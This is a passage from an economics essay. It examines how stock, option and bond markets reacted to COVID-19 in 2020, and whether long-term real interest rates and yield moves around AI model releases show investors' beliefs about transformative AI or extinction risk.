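Investors were paying attention to the virus before it spread in Italy. Ramelli and Wagner divided early 2020 into phases called Incubation (2 to 17 January), Outbreak (20 January to 21 February) and Fever (24 February to 20 March). They then compared American companies within the same industry.

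In the first two phases, companies that did business with China returned 2.27 percentage points less than similar companies that did not. Most of this gap arose in the Outbreak phase, but a small gap had already appeared before 20 January. The gap is more striking because the United States and China signed a trade agreement on 15 January, which should have helped American exporters. Chinese exports dropped sharply towards the end of January, so investors seem to have foreseen the disruption to trade a few weeks ahead.

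The average company lost almost 39 per cent between 2 January and 20 March, almost all of it in the Fever phase. By then China was bringing its epidemic under control, and companies that traded with it no longer did worse than others. Investors were now more worried about companies that might run out of money. A company with a debt ratio one standard deviation above the average lost about 3 percentage points more than a similar company with average debt. Companies with plenty of cash did better. Food retailers did relatively well, while hotels, restaurants and other consumer services were among the worst performers.

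Managers had also been discussing the virus. On 22 January, United Airlines became the first American company to bring it up in a call with investors. Investors therefore knew about the epidemic in January, but they priced it mainly as a problem for trade with China.

### How far should shares have fallen by 19 February?

If a global pandemic would cut share prices by a third, and investors were indifferent to risk, a 20 per cent chance of one should have lowered prices by about 7 per cent. But the S&P 500 was about 2 per cent higher on 19 February than on the eve of the Wuhan lockdown. To offset a 7 per cent fall and still produce that gain, other news would have had to raise share prices by about 9 per cent in four weeks.

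The answer depends on how much damage investors expected a pandemic to do. If they expected a repeat of 1918, with a loss of about 7 per cent, the effect would have been much smaller:

| Chance of a global pandemic | Fall in shares if a pandemic costs 7 per cent | Fall if it costs a third |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.5 per cent | 16.7 per cent |

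Published warnings had become much more serious by early February. Ramelli and Wagner recall in *COVID-19 and the Stock Market* (2020) that on 15 January the World Economic Forum ranked infectious diseases tenth among global risks by impact and rated them quite unlikely. By 5 February the economist Scott Sumner was quoting a news report that many leading experts thought a pandemic was now likely. If "likely" meant at least a 50 per cent chance, the right-hand column gives a fall of about 17 per cent, which investors would certainly have noticed, whereas they could have missed a fall of 3.5 per cent among ordinary price movements.

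Investors could therefore have believed the disease experts and still paid high prices for shares, provided they did not expect governments to close much of the economy. Baker and colleagues think these closures, together with people's own decisions to stay at home, were the main reason shares fell so far. Deaths alone are an unlikely explanation, because by late June 2020 the disease had killed a far smaller proportion of Americans than influenza had in 1918. Broken supply chains are also an unlikely explanation, because American shares hardly moved while the epidemic was worst in China. Closures also did more damage than they would have in 1918, when 61 per cent of workers were in farming or manufacturing, compared with 10 per cent now. Investors had known about the Wuhan lockdown since January, but may have doubted that a Western government would order anything similar until Italy did.

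Option prices allow a stricter test because they do not require an estimate of how the share index would have moved without the virus. The VIX, an index calculated from option prices, measures the implied movement in share prices over the next 30 days. It closed at about 14 on the day of the share index's record high, well below its historical average of 20, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic*.

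A VIX of 14 means a volatility of 14 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent over a month (14 divided by the square root of 12). If shares have a chance *p* of losing a third of their value within the month, that risk alone produces a monthly volatility of

33 × √(p(1 − p)) per cent

If investors had seen a 20 per cent chance of the crash that happened over the following month, the expected standard deviation of returns would have been about 13 per cent a month, and the VIX should have been about 46. A VIX of 14 implies a chance of at most about 1.5 per cent, even if shares had no other reason to move, so investors clearly did not expect the crash.

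Jackwerth found no noticeable concern about the pandemic in option prices on 20 February 2020, even for options that ran until December and so could have reflected investors' fears of a pandemic later in the year.

### The dispute over market efficiency

In April 2020, Sumner described on Econlib some people who had read the same public news and reached a different conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a long-standing believer in efficient markets, had shared a very pessimistic article about the virus on 17 February. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had made a lot of money by betting against shares. By mid-March, Yudkowsky was wondering whether markets fail to respond efficiently to some kinds of unusual events. He later made some money by buying shares on 23 March, the day they reached their lowest point.

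On 5 February, Sumner wrote that the stock market seemed to disagree with the experts who expected a pandemic. He had no strong opinion about who was right, but he kept his shares, which suggested to him that he had leaned towards the market's view. He later wrote, "I was wrong," and said that he now believed in efficient markets slightly less.

His main defence was that containment had looked possible. SARS had done little damage outside China and its neighbours, and China was quickly bringing the new epidemic under control. On 20 February the United States had only 15 known cases. The next day, for the first time, several countries outside China each reported at least ten new cases, and heavy selling began the following Monday. By this account, investors reacted promptly once they had evidence that the virus was spreading outside China.

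This explains why investors did not treat a pandemic as certain, but not why they treated it as almost impossible. One of Sumner's readers suggested that investors might have seen a 50 per cent chance of disaster and been unlucky. In that case share prices should already have been about 17 per cent lower in mid-February, and the bad news should then have cut them by a further fifth. Instead they fell by a third from a record high, which is consistent with investors having thought a severe pandemic very unlikely.

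John Rekenthaler argued in Morningstar's *Almost nobody knew* that investors had been "rationally wrong", because every year researchers predict dozens of disasters that never happen or hardly affect shares, and no stock-market decline in living memory had begun with a disease. He could find nothing that Goldman Sachs had published about the coronavirus before 28 February.

Rekenthaler's friends accused him of arguing in a circle, because he could answer any evidence that investors should have foreseen the crisis by saying that high share prices proved otherwise. Rekenthaler took the complaint seriously, and Ferguson's argument about 1914 is circular in the same way. To avoid this, we have to judge the evidence without looking at prices. The experts' warnings of early February then count against the investors, and the success in containing SARS counts in their favour.

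The successful sceptics are also weaker evidence than they seem, since we hear about them only because they were right. If 2,000 commentators each have a 1 per cent chance of predicting a crash in any given month, about 20 will predict the right month by luck. One of Sumner's readers knew of somebody who had foreseen this pandemic but had also wrongly predicted the previous three. The hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman reportedly made 10,000 per cent by betting that investors would demand more interest from risky companies. But Rekenthaler points out that Ackman's fund had lost money every year from 2015 to 2018, so his clients could not have known that 2020 would be different.

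The sceptics still deserve some credit, because many of them had given the correct reason. They expected a virus that spread easily to escape from China, and it did. Testing whether they can do better than investors in general would require recording their predictions about many outbreaks in advance.

Few of them seem to have traded on a large scale. Another of Sumner's readers sold only a few shares short before the crash, because he trusted the market more than his own judgement. If many people defer to the market like this, as Keynes thought they did, prices do not reflect what they know.

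Sumner saw no way to profit from the market's mistake in future. He expected investors to be at least as likely to overreact to the next virus as to underreact. He may well be right, but his argument supports only the claim that investors can't reliably beat the market. A government deciding in February 2020 whether to buy masks needed to know how likely a pandemic was. Share prices gave it no useful warning, even if no trader could have known in advance which expert to follow.

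### The slow reaction after Italy

Several peer-reviewed studies found that prices still reacted slowly in the weeks after the Italian outbreak, when the argument that containment looked possible no longer applies. The clearest evidence comes from VIX futures, contracts that let traders bet on the index's level at a later date. Cheng (2020) compared their prices with statistical forecasts that a trader could have made at the time.

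Buyers of these futures usually pay somewhat more than the forecast, because the contracts gain value in a crash and so work like insurance. In late February and early March 2020 they paid much less than the forecast. The VIX stood at 33 on 2 March, and two weeks later it passed its record from the 2008 financial crisis. A trader who followed the forecasts and bought futures would have made a large profit. The published version, *Volatility Markets Underreacted to the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reports that futures stayed too cheap until mid-April and calls this a puzzle for standard theories.

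Hindsight affects this result less than stories about successful sceptics, because the forecasts used only information available at the time. But the result comes from a single crisis. Traders may have expected the VIX to fall back quickly because it had done so after most earlier scares, and one exception does not show that relying on this pattern was a bad rule.

Contracts on dividends also reacted late. Investors can buy futures that pay the dividends of all companies in an index for one particular year. Gormsen and Koijen found that on 5 March, contracts on the next year's dividends were only a few per cent cheaper than in early January. By 20 March, dividend futures on the S&P 500 had fallen by more than 30 per cent, and those on large European companies by more than 40 per cent. Lockdowns hurt the next year or two of profits most, so these contracts should have been among the first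 to fall if investors had expected lockdowns.

Jackwerth dates the full reaction of option prices to 16 March. Prices of options expiring in December then implied a 42 per cent weight on the S&P 500 ending the year around 1,505 and a 58 per cent weight on it ending around 2,966, not far below its level before the crisis. After adjusting these weights for risk aversion, Jackwerth estimated that investors expected the index to be about 3,009 in December.

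He also examined who had bought protection, and found no clear pattern in the four weeks before 20 February. Over the next few weeks, member firms of the options clearing house moderately reduced their exposure to a fall, but professional customers, a group that includes hedge funds and large banks, bought options that gained if shares rose. Ordinary customers bought most of their protection after mid-March, too late for much of it to help. These trades are hard to reconcile with the idea that professional investors as a group had understood the danger.

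*Health risk and the efficient market hypothesis in the time of COVID-19* (Vasileiou, Samitas and colleagues, 2021) goes further and calls the market's response in some periods irrational. Calling it slow is easier to defend, because investors had little experience of lockdowns to help them estimate the damage. But by the first week of March Italy had given them some, and the prices of VIX futures and dividend contracts still reflected very little of it.

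### The rebound and the central banks

By the end of April the S&P 500 had risen 30 per cent from its low on 23 March, and by 20 July it was only 4 per cent below its February record. This quick recovery makes investors' calm in February look less foolish, but it doesn't show that February's price was right. A trader who sold at the record and bought back at the low would have owned about 50 per cent more shares.

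Gormsen and Koijen's work helps explain both the fall and the recovery. Before the crisis, the next ten years of dividends made up only about 20 per cent of the value of shares. Even if companies had paid no dividends until 2030 and then returned to normal, share prices should have fallen by only a fifth, as long as investors valued later dividends as they had before. They fell by a third. Gormsen and Koijen conclude that investors had started to demand a much higher return for holding shares, which lowered the value of distant dividends. By 20 July those distant dividends were worth about as much as before the crisis, and almost all of the remaining loss was in the value of the next ten years' dividends.

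Central banks probably contributed to the recovery, but nobody knows exactly how much. The Federal Reserve announced its lending programmes on 23 March, and shares rose sharply the next day, when Congress was also close to agreeing on its stimulus bill. These events were too close together for an event study to separate their effects. Between 20 and 26 March the S&P 500 rose by about 10 per cent, while contracts on near-term dividends became slightly cheaper. Investors therefore seem to have become less afraid of a lasting collapse without expecting better profits that year.

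Ramelli and Wagner tested the Federal Reserve's role in the rebound by looking at companies with a lot of debt and little cash, which had the most to gain from easier lending. These companies did better than others for three days after the announcement, but lost the advantage within ten days. Investors seem to have worried somewhat less about them after 9 April, when the Federal Reserve expanded its programmes. Ramelli and Wagner also suggest other explanations. Investors may have believed the worst was over, technology companies stood to gain from lasting changes in how people worked, and private investors may have been gambling on a recovery.

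Government action also makes it hard to measure what the disease itself did to share prices. Marc Weidenmier, one of the economists who studied the 1918 influenza, says in Chapman University's *The Pandemic Effect* that lockdowns, trillions of dollars of stimulus and interest-rate cuts affected the market at the same time. Between late March and mid-April, American shares rose while daily deaths climbed to about 2,000. Investors may have feared even more deaths than that, but they were also responding to the rescue of the economy. Rising share prices were therefore not good evidence that the epidemic was becoming less dangerous.

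## What markets say about AI extinction, and how the past is used to read them

In February 2020, anyone who took the warnings about COVID-19 seriously could have made money from them, so calm prices were good evidence that few investors took them seriously. Some commentators likewise argue that if AI were likely to kill everyone, investors would act on the danger and prices would reflect it.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok, has challenged people who expect AI to end the world to say whether they are betting against the market. In January 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* presented a more exact version of this challenge, an essay in which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish specified which price to watch.

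### The argument from interest rates

The essay is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might make people extremely rich or, if nobody can control it, kill them all. Under the interest-rate rule that economists applied to nuclear war, people who expect either outcome have less reason to save, so long-term real interest rates should rise. In an example from Chow and colleagues, a jump in growth from 2 to 30 per cent a year raises the real interest rate from 3 to 31 per cent.

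Actual rates were far below that. At the end of 2022 a 30-year US government bond yielded 1.6 per cent after inflation, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were making a mistake worth at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. Other writers soon used the same reasoning. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes an appendix arguing that investors share that view.

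To show that the rule works, Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They found a similar pattern in 39 rich countries since 1954, using ordinary bonds and growth not adjusted for inflation. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), added professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries and again found that expected growth raises long-term real rates.

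The finding is still disputed. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper also finds a positive relationship across countries, but that several earlier studies, many using shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative one. None of the countries ever grew at close to 30 per cent a year for long, so the data can't show how rates would behave if investors expected such growth.

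There is much less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how the risk of extinction affects interest rates, and thought the studies of Cold War saving and the missile crisis had severe limitations. They relied instead on studies of people whose own life expectancy changed or who learned that it was short. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills at around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

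These people planned less for a future they did not expect to see. But the danger from AI is a disputed forecast, unlike the personal and certain result of a genetic test. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that individuals saving less need not raise interest rates across a whole economy.

### How much a risk of extinction adds to a yield

The jump to 31 per cent assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. A moderate fear of extinction has a far smaller effect. Imagine a bond that makes a single inflation-protected payment in 30 years. If there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will be dead by then, the bond is worth 10 per cent less today. Spread over 30 years, that raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points. The same calculation for other risks gives:

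| Chance that everyone dies before the bond pays | Added to a 10-year yield (percentage points) | Added to a 30-year yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 10 per cent | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 25 per cent | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50 per cent | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Uncertainty also limits the effect of explosive growth on yields. If AI makes everyone extremely rich, an extra pound will be worth almost nothing to them, so a bond that pays a pound will be nearly as worthless as it would be after extinction. A 10 per cent chance of this outcome within 30 years therefore adds at most about 0.35 points to the 30-year yield, much less than a tenth of the 28-point jump in the example.

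Many people who worry about AI think the risk is roughly this size. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task was around 2060. An investor who shared both views would have seen less than a 5 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years, which would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the yield. Between March and December 2022, the 30-year real yield rose by more than 1.6 percentage points for other reasons.

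Nobody knows what the yield would be without AI, either. The rule in the essay's example gives 3 per cent with ordinary growth and no danger, but the 30-year yield averaged 0.7 per cent in 2022. That error of more than 2 percentage points is too large for the rule to reveal an extra 0.2 points.

Yields are much better evidence against confident predictions that extinction is near. If investors saw a 50 per cent chance of extinction within ten years and saved less as a result, the 10-year yield should be about 7 percentage points higher than otherwise. Chow and colleagues put most weight on this conclusion, writing that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

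### Why yields had risen by 2026

Real yields have risen a good deal since the essay appeared. The 30-year yield reached 3.02 per cent on 20 August 2026, a level investors had not seen for 25 years, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026). The 10-year yield was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. By 2 December 2026 it was 2.91 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

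If fear of extinction had caused the whole 1.3-point rise in the 10-year yield, investors would now see about a 12 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. But yields move this much for many reasons. The 10-year yield rose by 0.29 points between 6 and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes. A 3 per cent chance of extinction within ten years would add about the same amount.

Basil Halperin, now an economist at the University of Virginia, said in March that interest rates were still within historical norms and nowhere near what 30 per cent growth would imply (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He also thought it would be hard to tell from rates whether investors expected 5 per cent growth, which would itself be astonishing for the United States.

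Government debt is one obvious possible cause of the rise in real interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Their four estimates for the United States all rose by about 1 percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021. They added up the changes in three-day windows around 52 pieces of government budget news and around 26 dates on which companies released important AI models. Budget news accounted for about 20 per cent of the rise. Around the AI releases, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Federal Reserve meetings explained none of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

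The method picks up only what investors learned on those days. If investors slowly became more worried about public debt or AI, most of the effect would fall on other days. But the timing counts against AI as the main cause, because most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, and few investors paid attention to AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The data end in September 2025, before yields rose further in 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the increase in 10-year yields since late February 2026 was in real yields, so higher expected inflation cannot explain most of it. AI companies' borrowing is a plausible cause. A Reuters column cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI equipment and buildings will reach $7.6 trillion over five years. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, agrees that data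 centres push rates up but notes that weaker housing investment was offsetting this for the time being. A company that borrows to build a data centre expects customers for many years, so any rise caused by such borrowing does not suggest that anyone fears extinction.

Public concern about AI extinction is greater than bond prices might suggest, but the two are compatible. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, reported by Our World in Data, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and if every investor put the risk over the next 30 years at that level, the 30-year yield would rise by 0.03 percentage points. Like Gallup's questions about world war, the poll did not measure how likely people thought the disaster was.

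### Yields around the release of new models

Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect of AI news directly by tracking US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved the same way.

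The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. With windows of 15 trading days on either side of the release, dates picked at random within each year would produce a result this strong about 4 per cent of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With 30-day windows, they would do so 13 per cent of the time.

A new model can disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi also used predictions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its users moved their expected date for general AI closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. Under the rule, yields should have risen on news that brought either extinction or explosive growth closer. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) reports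 that the economists were "very, very surprised".

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this work. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted an earlier version and answered "No". Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because a chatbot would otherwise not affect government bond yields. We can't infer from either conclusion how likely investors think extinction is, because the study measures changes in yields, not investors' initial beliefs.

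Taken literally, the simplest model in the study implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited wealth) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to almost 3 points. That is hard to believe, because investors would have had to start out thinking the yearly chance was at least 3 per cent, and that belief alone should have pushed yields well above the 1.6 per cent of late 2022.

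Bond prices also count against this reading. Ordinary government bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones around the releases. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability can't alter their relative price, and something else must have changed too.

Several economists have suggested what it might be:

- AI may shift income from workers to shareholders. Workers who expect to be poorer want safe savings, and rich shareholders save much of what they gain. Both would lower yields even if the whole economy grew faster.
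- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer. Hanno Lustig, writing with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully allowed for it. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default.
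- The type of model may matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

A moderate fear of extinction would be almost impossible to detect with this method. Suppose investors think AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone once it is powerful enough, and a new model raises the chance of such AI within ten years from 40 to 42 per cent. The chance of extinction within ten years then rises from 4 to 4.2 per cent, and the 10-year yield should rise by 0.02 percentage points. The falls that Andrews and Farboodi measured were about five times as large, so any of the other effects could easily hide the rise.

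### What a frightened investor can do

Cowen's challenge assumes that someone who expects AI to cause extinction can profit from that belief. Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, a point Tabarrok made about nuclear war, so the bet has to pay earlier. Chow and colleagues suggested betting that real interest rates would rise. That bet pays if other investors start to expect extinction or explosive growth while there is still time to spend the winnings.

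Anyone who bet on rising yields in January 2023 has made money, because a rise from 1.6 to 3 per cent lowers the price of the single-payment 30-year bond by about a third. But the bet would have made the same profit whatever caused the rise, so the profit does not show that the investor was right about AI. Even someone certain of extinction has no reason to make the bet if she expects other investors to stay calm until the end, so her refusal may reflect only what she thinks of other investors.

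She can also spend her savings sooner, but for most people it makes sense to change their spending only slightly. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over 30 years is a risk of 0.35 per cent a year. The young men in the survey by Heimer and his colleagues already overestimated their yearly risk of dying by about four times that amount.

Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates depend on how much wealth worried people hold, not on how many of them there are, so a few rich investors could move rates. The reply is sound in principle, but much of the money in long-term bonds belongs to pension funds and insurers, which hold the bonds to cover payments they have promised, whatever their managers think about AI. Kotok suspects that such commitments explain why too few holders sold when the US Treasury tried to buy back long-term bonds in September 2026. If only a minority of traders expect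 extinction, they will struggle to move bond prices against so many committed holders.

Refusing to sell is therefore weak evidence that someone who says she fears AI extinction is insincere. But interest rates are still of some use, because if most savers, including the rich, were convinced of the danger, they would change how much they wanted to save.

### Why share prices are a poor guide

Good and bad news about AI can cancel out in the price of a share. For example, suppose a share trades at 100 before anyone thinks about AI. Investors then decide there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will raise its value to 150, a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which would make it worthless, and a 70 per cent chance that nothing changes. If we ignore interest and risk aversion, the share is still worth 100 (0.2 × 150 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 100).

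Even a good AI outcome would have an uncertain effect on share prices. Faster growth raises future profits, but Chow and colleagues point out that it also raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. Andrews and Farboodi found little reaction in the S&P 500 or the share price of the chip maker Nvidia around the release of new AI models. High share prices may even reflect fear, since investors may buy AI shares partly as protection against what AI could do to their incomes, as Andrew Chen suggests in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026).

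Shares seem to react to AI dangers that investors expect to survive. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay describing a future in which companies replace office workers with AI until consumers can no longer afford to spend. The essay spread widely, and American shares fell at about the same time, although nobody has shown that the essay caused the fall. Investors who feared this future could sell their shares and expect to use the money.

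### Fear of a poorer future

People who expect AI to leave them alive but poor have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. In theory, a small perceived risk of this outcome can hide a much larger perceived risk of extinction, which raises rates. In the example based on Barro's model, a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing half of output lowers the safe rate by 7 percentage points. A 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of the same loss would therefore cancel the 0.35 points that a 10 per cent risk of extinction adds to a 30-year yield.

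Chow and colleagues accept that recoverable disasters can lower real rates, though the effect shrinks if people expect an AI disaster to ruin the government too.

Expected changes in who owns what could raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argues that people will compete for wealth if they expect it to determine how much AI labour they control. Lenders would then demand far higher interest rates, between 10 and 16 per cent in his main scenarios. A year later he published a different model in which AI lowers the interest rate on safe bonds, because the people who buy them miss out on the gains from AI.

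If two fears with opposite effects on interest rates can always cancel out, no interest rate could be evidence against either fear, so the offset needs some support from another price. Fear of a recoverable disaster should make company bonds cheaper relative to government bonds, because companies are more likely to fail in a disaster. Andrews and Farboodi found no such drop around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress, although hopes of higher profits may have hidden it. The offset is a real possibility, but so far there is little direct evidence for it.

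### Which past disaster is the right comparison?

Both sides can find support in the past, partly because each earlier case resembles AI extinction in some ways and not in others:

| | 1914 | Late 1930s | October 1962 | Early 2020 | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long investors had clear public warnings | Less than two weeks | Several years | Days | About a month | Years, but disputed |
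| Recent example to learn from | Limited wars only | First World War | No war between nuclear powers | Pandemics that had hurt shares little | None |
| Where savings could be safe | Gold, American shares | Gold, American shares | Perhaps companies outside big cities | Safe bonds, cash | Nowhere |
| Could a correct bet pay? | Yes, after a delay | Usually | Only if markets survived | Yes | Only before the event |

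COVID-19 is the best precedent for the view that investors are too slow to understand AI. Specialists warned about a fast-growing danger, investors had never experienced anything quite like it, and several people who noticed the danger early held back because they trusted the market's judgment more than their own.

Some differences between the pandemic and AI extinction suggest that investors could miss the AI risk too, and others suggest the opposite. Investors missed the pandemic at first even though a correct bet paid within weeks, and they have less to gain from studying extinction. But they caught up within about two months of the Wuhan lockdown, and a delay that short can't explain why they would ignore AI for years. They corrected their mistake in response to case counts and the lockdown in Italy, whereas the decisive evidence that AI can kill everyone might arrive only when it is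 too late to trade.

Critics of the market use 1914 to argue that investors can be blind to a catastrophe that writers have described for decades. As in 1914, a small number of people make the important decisions about AI in private. Some people also assume that no company would knowingly build something that could destroy it, much as Angell's readers thought war too ruinous to start. But flat bond yields in July 1914 do not prove that investors were blind, because the war may have been unlikely until the last week, and a moderate rise in the risk would barely have moved the yield on consols. Moderate fears about AI also have little effect on long-term bonds, though for different reasons.

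The 1930s provide the strongest case for trusting investors. Investors had years of public news about Hitler, and by 1938 the price of gold and the flight from the pound showed that many were afraid. People have also been able to follow AI's progress for years, so a lack of warning doesn't explain calm prices well. But investors in 1938 remembered an earlier world war and knew which assets had survived it. Their fear was easy to see because they moved money from dangerous places to safer ones. Nobody can protect money from extinction by moving it, so the same degree of fear would be harder to detect in markets.

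October 1962 is the closest precedent to AI extinction in what investors stood to lose, because many Americans did not expect to survive a nuclear war. Christensen took the small fall in share prices as proof that the danger was small. *The Economist* held that most investors made no forecast, in which case prices would be a poor guide to the risk. Neither account fully fits the evidence, because share prices followed the public news and fell further for companies in likely target cities.

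That difference between companies could appear only because investors expected some companies, and some shareholders, to survive. AI extinction would spare no city, so researchers cannot look for a similar difference today. The missile crisis was also too short for most people to change how much they saved. Savers have years to adjust to AI risk, so saving and interest rates over the whole Cold War are a better comparison than share prices during the crisis. People who feared nuclear war tended to save less, but real interest rates stayed low through the 1960s even though that fear was widespread.
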